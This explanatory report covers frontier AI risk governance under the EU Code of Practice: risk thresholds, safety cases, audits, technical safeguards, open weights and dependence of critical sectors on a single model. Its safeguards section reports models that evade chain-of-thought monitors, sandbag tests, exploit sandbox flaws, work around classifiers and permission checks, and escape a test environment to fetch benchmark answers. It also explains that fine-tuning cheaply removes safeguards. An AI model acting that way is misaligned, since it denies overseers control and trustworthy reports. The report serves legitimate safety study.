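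A tier restrains a company only if reaching it has definite consequences. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 revision, objects that OpenAI didn't state how sure it must be that its safeguards work. It adds that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

Company frameworks also differ from the Code in what they cover. OpenAI deals with persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework, although harmful manipulation is one of the four risks for which the Code requires tiers. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's law.

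Companies can also change their tiers. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, matched levels of capability with required safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July, and its summary of the May version mentions a revised threshold. Some of these changes are sensible, since the models also changed quickly, but a limit restrains a company less if the company can rewrite it in the same month as a release.

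### Starting from the harm

A capability tier doesn't show how much risk a company is accepting. A company might set a strict tier for hacking and a lax one for biology without noticing, because the two aren't measured on the same scale. Koessler and colleagues propose first setting a *risk threshold*, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, and using it to decide where to set the capability tiers.

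Suppose regulators decide that a model may raise the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people by no more than 1 in 10,000. Analysts assume that 500 people a year would attempt such an attack. A model at level A raises each attempt's chance of success by 1 in 10 million, and a model at level B raises it by 1 in a million. The added risk is about 1 in 20,000 a year at level A, which is within the limit, and 1 in 2,000 at level B, which is five times the limit. The tier that requires safeguards should therefore start at level B, where the safeguards would have to stop at least 80% of the attempts.

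If 5,000 people would try, however, level A is already five times over the limit. A guess about how many people would try is hard to check. In Murray and colleagues' cybercrime study, for example, the experts disagreed over the number of attacks.

Koessler and colleagues accept that the weakness of such estimates is the main argument against risk thresholds. A threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues recommend that, for now, risk thresholds should inform companies' tiers and decisions but not determine them, and that companies should rely mainly on capabilities, which are easier to test. Even a rough threshold helps because a company has to choose it before seeing its new model's results, and a risk is much easier to accept after spending heavily on the model that creates it.

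How risky a model appears also depends on what it is compared with. If a rival already sells a similar model, a company can argue that its own adds almost no risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that if companies may also count models they only expect rivals to release, each could behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

### Have AI companies weakened the standard?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object to the whole approach in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They write mainly about military uses of AI, but much of their argument applies more widely. They accuse AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean using the vocabulary of safety engineering while dropping its requirements.

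Part of the criticism is about who decides whether a risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found risk analysis in the nuclear industry. Starr thought that in a democracy technical experts should measure a risk, and elected governments and the public should decide whether to accept it. A company that sets its own tiers both measures the risk and decides whether to accept it. The history of the Canvey Island limit supports their argument, because ministers made the decision and Parliament discussed it.

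Koessler and colleagues largely agree on this point. They call regulators the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds, but encourage companies to experiment because regulators haven't yet done so. The Code goes a little further by requiring signatories to justify their tiers to a public authority, though companies still choose the tiers themselves. Koessler and colleagues also expect companies to consider whether a competitor is about to release a similar model. Khlaaf and Myers West think this kind of pressure should have no influence on safety limits.

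Khlaaf and Myers West also criticize what companies measure. They argue that in safety engineering, a system is safe or unsafe for a particular use in particular surroundings, so general tests of a model's capabilities can't show that it is safe. They contrast companies' promises to avoid "large-scale catastrophe" with *safety integrity levels*, an engineering scale for protective systems. At the strictest level, a system may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

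An engineer could show with 95% confidence that the program controlling valves at the fuel depot meets the standard by running about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure. Nobody can say what a realistic trial is for the underlying model, because the same model also writes hospital letters and reads loan applications. This supports the view that somebody has to assess each dangerous use. Capability tests are still useful, because a provider has to decide whether to release a model before it knows all the uses. Chemical law also starts with a crude measure, the number of tonnes on a site, but that measure only determines who must prove their safety.

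### Claim, argument and evidence

Many older industries ask for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to energy, petrochemicals and transport. Companies in these industries once showed safety by following design rules, but after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics argued that the rules didn't make companies think about their systems as a whole. The 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people, led to British regulations in 1992 that required a safety case for every offshore installation. The safety reports that large chemical sites write under the Seveso rules serve much the same purpose.

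Under HSE's guidance for those sites, the company essentially has to explain what more it can do to reduce the risks and why it hasn't done it.

A safety case for the electricity company's coding agent might *claim* that the agent will cause a fatal power cut less than once in 5,000 years. The *argument* would be that a dangerous change has to get past the tests, the reviewers, the staged rollout and a fourth barrier, and that these rarely fail together. The *evidence* would include the results of planting 200 dangerous changes in a copy of the system. The case would also state its *scope*, for example that it holds only for this version of the agent and these substations. A reviewer who doubts the claim can then challenge a specific part of the argument, such as the assumption that the barriers rarely fail together, which would be false if they all tended to miss the same dangerous changes.

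Buhl and colleagues sketch a different argument for a general-purpose model, which is that it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. Their illustrative claim is that the model has a chance below 1 in 10 million a year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. That is 100 times stricter than HSE's line would be if it extended to 1,000 deaths. The sketch relies on capability tests, expert opinion and forecasts, which could hardly support such a low probability. They say that such a case might not be sound even for models in the near future.

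*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) adds that a safety case can give high assurance only if someone has searched systematically for hazards, because the argument covers only the dangers its writers thought of. It also cites Greenblatt's prediction that AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance cases, because they would have to secure their models well enough and deal with models that scheme against their developers.

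The Code's Model Report has most of the ingredients of a safety case. The table compares them.

| Safety case | Model Report | Main shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that the system is safe enough | Claim that the systemic risks are acceptable | The provider defines "acceptable" |
| Argument that links the evidence to the claim | Detailed justification, including the safety margins | No required structure, so gaps are harder to spot |
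| Evidence | Relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and any available outside reports | Mostly about the model, with less about particular uses |
| Scope | Foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail | No fixed operating environment |
| Independent review before a decision | The AI Office receives the report | The provider can release the model without approval |

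The timing is also looser than in the chemical industry. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it has supplied an interim version with its reasons for proceeding.

### A safety case for a conclusion already reached

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's report of the official inquiry, found that fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe, a danger that had been in the design for decades. The aircraft's safety case should have exposed this danger, but the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. They treated the work as a paperwork exercise and left many of the hazards open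 or unclassified. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

A provider could easily repeat this mistake. The people who write a Model Report usually work for a company that has already spent heavily on the model and wants to sell it, and they can point to earlier models that caused no catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that safety cases can give false assurance. They found little empirical evidence on how well the method works, although most practitioners consider it effective. Khlaaf and Myers West mention one remedy, which is to include "defeaters" in the case, or specific reasons a claim might be false. For the Nimrod, a defeater could have been that 30 years without this fire doesn't show that the pipe and the fuel are safely apart. This still depends on someone wanting to find the flaw, and an outsider has less reason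 to avoid finding one.

### Checks by outsiders

The Code gives outsiders a role after a model's release as well as before it. Unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed, the provider must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the model's written reasoning. The provider can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on matters such as users' data and disclosure, and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

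Testing a model doesn't reveal whether the company keeps its promises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine the whole company, including its security, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally. It describes four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, the proposed near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at the third or fourth level.

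Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the conditions behind them change, which could be within days. To keep auditors independent, they suggest requiring them to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and answer to a body that audits them. They also want new ways to pay for audits, since an auditor may hesitate to offend the company that pays it. Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would probably gain work from it.

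When the proposal appeared in January 2026, most outside assessments relied on public information and on products that anyone could use. Brundage and colleagues found that when a company showed assessors confidential material, it usually did so under a private contract whose terms the public rarely saw. The company could also strongly influence what the assessors examined, when they examined it and what they published. Even an auditor with much deeper access could only report that a risk seems too high, and under the Code the company would still decide whether to release the model.

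## Safeguards that developers place in and around a model

A provider that finds a model's risks too high can add safeguards and then assess the model again. Commitment 5 of the Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires these safeguards to suit the way the provider releases the model and to withstand attempts to defeat them. The Code gives eight examples of safeguards but doesn't require any particular one.

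Suppose someone wants a model's help to attack a hospital's computers. The model has to be capable enough at hacking, and it has to comply with the request. The exchange has to get past any filters, the attacker's account has to allow this kind of work, and the model needs tools that can reach the hospital's network. A developer can put a barrier at each of these points, but the barriers add less protection if one trick defeats several of them. An attacker who steals the model can avoid most of these barriers, so the developer also has to protect the model from theft.

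### Filtering the training data

A model is much less likely to help with a biological weapon if it never learned the relevant biology. *Deep Ignorance* searched every training document for terms such as "pathogen". About one document in twelve contained at least two of these terms. In one version, a small language model then decided whether to remove each of these documents, which took less than 1% of the computation used in training. Models trained on the filtered data did much worse than unfiltered models on questions related to biological threats and about as well on other subjects.

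The filtered models could still use dangerous information from a request or a search tool. An attacker with a copy of the model can also *fine-tune* it, or train it further on a smaller set of data. Restoring the missing knowledge took up to about 300 million tokens of text, over ten times as much as undoing safeguards that developers add after training. But the original training used 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker who already had suitable text could restore the knowledge for about $50 of computing time.

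Maiwald and colleagues also trained protein models of several sizes on data with viral proteins either included or filtered out. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones (plausible range 13% to 60%) at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, compared with 99% as much for other proteins. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on the missing proteins restored its performance for at most $79. The downloadable version of ESM3 relies on the same kind of filtering.

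In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) got a more encouraging result by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with about one-thirtieth when they removed whole documents. These results are consistent with fine-tuning needing few resources, because an attacker has to supply only the knowledge that was removed.

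Filtering seems to work less well for hacking. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%. Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed but took away only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. One likely reason is that exploiting a flaw draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

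### Training the model to refuse

After the main training, developers reward a model for declining harmful requests and for helping with harmless ones. This stops many people who simply ask for harmful help, but the underlying knowledge remains in the model. A *jailbreak*, a request worded to get around the training, can still bring it out. An attacker who has a copy of the model can usually remove the refusals with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, according to Maiwald and colleagues.

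Newer models don't always refuse harmful requests more reliably. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for approved users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It also accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Claude Opus 5. It rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Adding safety instructions to each conversation improved its responses to harmful requests.

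OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released the same month, as much harder to jailbreak than its predecessor. Astra can also refuse a wider range of requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

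Refusal training would have done nothing for the fuel depot, where the program carried out a legitimate request to fill a tank.

### Filters and monitors

A *classifier* is a program, often a smaller AI model, that reads requests or answers and flags the dangerous ones. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the model before Fable 5.1, it passed flagged requests to a less capable model instead of simply blocking them. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes affect harmless requests.

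False alarms are hard to avoid when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of a million daily requests come from attackers. A classifier that catches 95 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other requests will flag about 10,000 harmless ones. A stricter setting stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate users, such as security staff protecting a hospital.

Anthropic decides what to block partly by type of work. Since Opus 5, it has allowed its public models to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. Its safeguards still block searches for flaws in finished programs without the source code, which Anthropic says is more often an attacker's task. Fable 5.1's classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, and Anthropic had found no jailbreak of critical severity by the time of release.

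While these classifiers look for misuse by people, other monitors look for misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI runs such monitoring whenever Astra uses tools for outside customers. Inside the company, its monitors also read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. But Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include incriminating details. When OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which people told the model to hide something, so it shows what Astra can do more than what it tends to do.

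Monitors and other safeguards also have to be running wherever the model is working, including when a provider tests or uses it internally. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. This implies that those safeguards weren't protecting the model at the time.

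### Limits on access and tools

Fable 5.1, the public version, has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, which only people and organisations that pass Anthropic's checks can use directly. Approved biologists and security specialists can use Mythos 5.1 for work that Fable 5.1 blocks. OpenAI similarly planned to offer Astra's most advanced hacking abilities first to a group of testers and then to more people working on defence. If vetting works, a strict filter for the public does less harm to legitimate research. But an approved user can turn out to be dishonest or have their password stolen. There seems to be no published figure for how often vetting lets the wrong person in.

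Releasing a model in stages, like the electricity company's rollout, also helps against mistakes that show up early. But a fault in the letter program that takes two years to show up will probably have reached all 1,000 hospitals by then.

Limits on tools restrict what a model can do even if every earlier barrier has failed. For example, OpenAI restricted internet access for the part of its ChatGPT agent that runs code. Developers also run agents in a *sandbox*, a closed-off part of a computer. Removing the fuel depot program's control of the valves would be a similar limit.

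These limits fail when the sandbox has a flaw or someone grants too many permissions. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August 2026 to look up a benchmark's answers online. In Anthropic's own use, Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, and very occasionally started other agents with those checks switched off. It did these things in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored outputs, while trying to finish its user's task. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophe from its model's own behaviour as "low", up from "very low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests made it less certain.

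The provider often doesn't decide which tools a model gets, because downstream companies can add their own.

### Protecting the weights from theft

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the filters, vetting or tool limits, and can fine-tune away its refusals. Commitment 6 of the Code therefore requires providers to set a *security goal* specifying which attackers they mean to keep out. These must include outside groups roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major existing attack infrastructure, as well as dishonest insiders. The goal must also cover any other attackers the provider expects. For a leading model, these could include governments, although the Code doesn't mention them.

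Under the Code, insiders include AI models as well as people, because a model might try to copy itself out of the company. The listed measures include a register of every device that holds the weights, strong encryption, background checks, sandboxes around models and frequent simulated attacks. A provider can replace a measure with another that achieves the same purpose.

One measure limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the class of models with 3 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, such a model takes up 3 trillion bytes. A thief could copy it in 50 minutes at a billion bytes a second but would need almost a year at 100,000 bytes a second, giving the security team far longer to notice. An insider who walks out with a storage device avoids this limit, so the Code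 also includes controls on copying and on entry to data centres.

OpenAI tightened its isolation of Astra and encrypted the copies of the model saved during training. Outsiders can't easily judge how well such measures work. Anthropic's system card of more than 200 pages has long chapters on refusals and misbehaviour, but none on the security of the weights. Publishing details of the security measures could help a thief, so a confidential review may be the only practical check.

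### Who is responsible inside the company

Every one of these barriers depends on people who can spend money on it and delay a release when it isn't ready. Commitment 8 requires providers to assign responsibility for systemic risk at all levels of the company. A large provider can comply by giving out four roles:

- A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages the risks.
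- Executives who run research or product development *own* the risks that their work creates, and manage the response to serious incidents.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work. That person can't also run research or product development.
- A head of internal audit, or someone similar, tells the board whether the whole process is adequate.

The risk owner can change the product but also has a strong reason to release it on time. The risk officer has less to gain from the release and can take a warning to the board. A similar route might have helped the engineers who warned against launching *Challenger*, but only if the board had listened. The Code gives the risk officer no veto. It also doesn't specify who may switch off a model outside working hours, and Carlucci and colleagues couldn't find this in companies' public documents either.

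People in these roles must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The company must also promote a "healthy risk culture". Possible signs include staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, internal reports that lead to action, and no retaliation against people who give information to the authorities. The chairs who led the drafting thought the law gave such people too little protection, and in July 2025 they asked the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel.

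CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, judged the Code's measures much more rigorous than the best existing practice. It regretted that companies have to publish only summaries of their safety documents, and only in some cases, which will make it hard for the public to tell whether a company's risk officer has any real influence.

### What 76 experts thought would work

In August 2024, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues invited 303 experts to rate 27 safeguards, and 76 completed the survey (*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, 2024). They rated how far they agreed that each safeguard would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, serious threats to public health and safety (including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones), and harmful bias and discrimination. They also chose the ten safeguards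 they thought would work best together.

Eight measures did well on both criteria. The table shows the lowest and highest shares of experts who agreed, across the four kinds of risk.

| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would reduce the risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
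| Outside review of how the company tests its models | 63–83% |
| Outside audit of the model before release | 62–87% |
| Risk committees, risk officers and internal audit | 59–79% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% |
| Limits set by a third party that halt development or release | 51–78% |

Almost two-thirds of the experts included outside audits among their ten measures. Only one of the eight measures, filtering, is a technical barrier around the model. Measures that rely on the company alone received less support unless they came with independent oversight. At least 91% of the experts considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible. They had the most doubts about checking customers' identities, which 9% thought infeasible.

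The survey measured opinions, not the effects of the safeguards. The experts had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator enforced it. Uuk and colleagues accept that this may have made some measures look more effective than they would be in practice. The survey also left out most questions of cost, and experts who agreed that a measure would work didn't necessarily want governments to adopt it.

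Only six of the 76 respondents (7.9%) worked in industry, compared with 17.2% of those invited. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to finish the long questionnaire, which another 29 people started and abandoned. Even with a random sample of this size, each percentage would have a margin of error of about ten points, so the order of the measures in the table means little. The result for one lower-rated measure, sharing safety cases with a regulator, may also be unreliable because the published list gives it the same description as a different measure. The survey does support the conclusion that specialists in quite different risks wanted outsiders to check the companies' work.

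### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. The developer can't monitor those copies, vet their users or limit their tools. It can publish a safer version later, but it can't recall the old one or make anyone switch. The effects of data filtering and refusal training remain after release, but users can undo them.

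The British and American government institutes that test AI models, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. In a simulated company network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, but the testers had switched off their outer safeguards to measure their full ability, and the public versions run with them on. No one was defending the simulated network, so these results don't show how K3 would do against a well-protected company.

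The duty to protect a model's weights ends when the provider publishes them, and it doesn't apply to a model less capable than one already available for download. Guarding the weights in these cases does little good, because a thief could legally download the same model or a better one. But each strong open model may exempt several weaker closed models from the duty.

Publishing weights still has good reasons behind it. Researchers can look inside an open model and find faults that its developer missed, and the filtering experiments depended on full access to the models. Open weights also keep a few companies from controlling the technology. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' notes to anyone.

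Supporters can add that a model does little extra harm if equally dangerous ones are already available. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's hacking test. By that measure, Moonshot's cuts mattered more than their size suggests, because they lowered its model's score from 90.5% to 81%, taking it from above to below that of a model people could already download. But comparisons with rivals' models could excuse one risky release after another. The argument also depends on getting the assessment right the first time. An open release needs a wider safety margin because a company that underestimates the danger can't restrict the model the next day, as it could with a closed one.

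### Which safeguards help against slow harm?

The table sorts the safeguards by whether they would help against a sudden accident or attack, or against the gradual loss of trust in the hospital letters. The entries are rough judgements.

| Safeguard | Sudden accident or attack | Slow decline in the hospital letters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Attacks that need specialist knowledge | No |
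| Refusal training | Mainly attacks | No, because the requests are legitimate |
| Filters and monitors | Both, if they act in time | Only if someone compares many letters |
| Vetted or staged access | Vetting for attacks, stages for accidents | Only for faults that show up early |
| Limits on tools and autonomy | Both | Only if doctors write some letters themselves |
| Protecting the weights | Attacks | No |
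| Risk roles and culture | Both | Possibly, if someone's job covers it |

Most of the technical barriers are designed to stop a person with bad intentions or a model that breaks its rules, and the hospital letters involve neither. A classifier that reads one letter at a time will detect nothing dangerous, because a suspected diagnosis reported as confirmed looks like any other diagnosis.

Training could help if it taught the model to say when it is unsure. Anthropic tests something close to this by asking models factual questions they must answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The newer model is more capable but could be worse for the hospital, because a doctor can look up a missing fact more easily than notice a false one.

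Some of the experts in Uuk and colleagues' survey had similar doubts about organisational measures. They thought emergency drills suited fast-moving dangers better than bias or damage to democracy, and that outside audits could miss risks that develop slowly. Several suggested comparing different versions of a model in use, as social media companies do with their recommendations. For example, half of the 1,000 hospitals could use a version that marks every unconfirmed diagnosis, and researchers could count how often family doctors in each group repeat the tests.

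## Reducing dependence on a single model in critical sectors

Hospitals that use a model to write letters need another way to write them if the provider's computers fail, because filters and refusal training don't help during an outage. Somebody also needs to know beforehand how many hospitals the same failure would affect. Financial regulators have the most practice with this kind of problem, because they have long supervised banks so closely connected to others that one failure could spread.

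*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) was written for the scientific advisory committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system. It describes the tools regulators use. Banks whose failure would do the most damage must hold extra capital, and other rules limit how much a bank can have at stake with any one borrower. The central bank can also lend to a sound bank that runs short of cash.

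Cecchetti and colleagues think these tools will probably be enough for AI once regulators have adjusted them, but they accept that dependence on a few AI providers may require "fundamental changes beyond the current prudential framework". The second view is more convincing for outages, because extra capital would help a bank survive the cost of losing its model for three days but wouldn't let its customers make payments during that time.

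### Finding out who depends on which model

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Each firm must keep a register of its technology service contracts. To decide which suppliers were critical, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities first collected these registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The authorities considered how much the financial system relied on a supplier, whether it supported essential activities and how easily firms could replace it.

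In November 2025 EU regulators designated 19 suppliers as critical under DORA. The list includes telecommunications companies and specialist financial technology firms as well as cloud providers (TLT, *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*), although Cecchetti and colleagues describe DORA's oversight as limited to cloud computing. An overseer can demand information from these suppliers, inspect them and recommend changes, but Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that the overseer's power over cloud providers could still be limited. The need for oversight is clearer, since outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual report under DORA (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

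A register of contracts may not show that several suppliers depend on the same AI model. Suppose a hospital buys programs for letters, appointments and X-ray reports from three firms. Its register lists three suppliers, but if all three build on the same model, one outage could stop all three programs. A useful register would name the model behind each program, the work it does and how long the hospital could manage without it. The European Central Bank (ECB) has recommended that financial firms map their dependence on AI and cloud providers in this way, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*.

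Each hospital could complete its own entry correctly and still not know that 999 others had named the same model. Cecchetti and colleagues give the example of the insurer AIG, which got into trouble in 2008. Firms that had contracts with AIG couldn't see most of its other commitments, and they rushed to close their positions when they found out about them. Only an authority that collects all the registers can count how many hospitals depend on each model. It would have to guard that information, because a list of the models that hospitals can't do without would help an attacker choose a target.

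### No dedicated AI developer on the lists yet

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is among the 19 suppliers overseen under DORA, but Google Cloud and Microsoft, which sell AI as well as cloud services, are. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that dedicated AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who helps to lead the oversight, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining.

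Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties". A parliamentary committee wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. The Treasury designated four cloud providers in July, including Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and five more companies in November, including Bloomberg and BlackRock (Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is a dedicated AI developer. Oversight covers only the services the financial system relies on, so designating a cloud company doesn't necessarily bring its AI models under supervision.

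In April 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden wrote that financial firms did not yet seem to be using the more advanced forms of AI in ways that threatened the financial system, but that the risks would probably grow, perhaps rapidly (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden, 2026). By November, an ECB paper had warned that relying on a few AI providers could expose financial firms to the same risks even when they used AI for different tasks (EconoTimes, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*, 2026).

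Waiting is risky because regulators may not catch up in time. Parliament created the British regime in 2023, and the first designations took effect in July 2026. A model could spread through the banking system in much less than three years. Both regimes also cover only finance, so a model used by every hospital would not qualify for designation unless financial firms depended on it too.

### Rehearsing a failure

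In a bank stress test, a regulator describes a crisis, such as a deep recession with falling house prices. Each bank calculates what it would lose, and the regulator checks whether its remaining capital would be enough. The same committee of MPs called for stress tests specific to AI. Breeden agreed that such tests were valuable, and said the Bank is analysing how AI could affect the economy and financial markets and adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. With foreign counterparts, it is also simulating markets to find out when AI trading agents would buy or sell together.

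A hospital could test how it would cope with a three-day outage. In an invented example, the hospital sends 300 letters a day, and a doctor needs 15 minutes to write one by hand, which makes 75 hours of work a day. If the doctors can spare a total of 30 hours a day, they can write 120 letters, and 180 wait. After three days the backlog is 540. Once the program is working again, the doctors can check and sign 360 letters a day, 60 more than usual, so clearing the backlog takes another nine days.

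Based on this calculation, the hospital could rank patients by how urgently they need a letter, or use a one-page form that takes five minutes. With the form, the doctors could write 360 letters in their 30 hours, more than the 300 they need.

The figures depend on doctors still knowing how to write a letter from scratch. Cecchetti and colleagues cite research suggesting that people lose skills as they hand more tasks to AI. The hospital could switch the program off for one day a month, which would keep doctors in practice and show whether 15 minutes is realistic. This takes up doctors' time even in months when nothing goes wrong, so a busy hospital will be tempted to skip it.

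### A second supplier that makes different mistakes

A hospital could also keep a second model in reserve. In another invented example, the main model fails on 2% of letters. If the backup also fails on 2%, and does so independently, both fail on 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. But different models tend to make the same mistakes. If the backup fails on half of the letters that the main model gets wrong, both fail on 1% of letters, 25 times as many.

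The hospital wouldn't discover this by testing the backup alone, because it fails on 2% of letters in either case. The table shows the results for 1,000 hospitals that together send 300,000 letters a day and run both models on every letter.

| Result for a letter | Independent backup | Backup that shares half the failures |
|---|---|---|
| Only the main model fails | 5,880 | 3,000 |
| Only the backup fails | 5,880 | 3,000 |
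| Both fail | 120 | 3,000 |

A backup is useful only if someone notices that the main model has failed, and a wrong diagnosis is less obvious than an outage. The hospitals could ask doctors to check every letter on which the models disagree. Doctors would then check up to 11,760 letters a day with the independent backup and about 6,000 with the overlapping one. The smaller number would mean less work, and doctors could easily believe that the letters had improved. Yet if the models give the same wrong answer whenever both fail, 3,000 bad letters a day would go unchecked with the overlapping backup, compared with 120 with the independent one.

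The most important measure of a backup is how often it fails when the main model does. If a weaker backup failed on 5% of letters, independently of the main model, both models would fail on only 0.1% of letters, a tenth of the figure for the better backup with overlapping failures. To choose a backup, the hospital should collect letters that the main model got wrong and test each candidate on them.

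Suppliers can also fail together because they rent the same data centres or rely on the same investors. The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that the amount of money AI requires is making the financial system more vulnerable to setbacks (Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026)). If investors pulled back, a hospital's main AI supplier and its backup could both be in financial trouble.

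A backup that nobody uses may also turn out not to work. Wraight reports that Form3, a payments company that Britain designated in November, runs its services across several cloud providers at once. Each provider handles real work every day, so faults show up early. This costs more than keeping one provider in reserve, and it is harder to do with AI models because two models given the same notes will write different letters.

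### Room for everyone who switches

Suppose two AI providers each serve 500 hospitals and normally use 80% of their computing capacity. Every hospital names the other provider as its backup. If one provider fails, the other faces demand equal to 160% of its capacity and can serve only 625 of the 1,000 hospitals. A backup plan that would work for one hospital can therefore fail when many hospitals need it at the same time.

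If *n* equal providers share the work, the others can take over from any one that fails only if each normally uses no more than (*n* − 1)/*n* of its capacity. This limit is 50% with two providers, which leaves half of all the equipment idle, and 80% with five. Having more providers therefore lowers the cost of spare capacity, as long as hospitals can switch to any of them.

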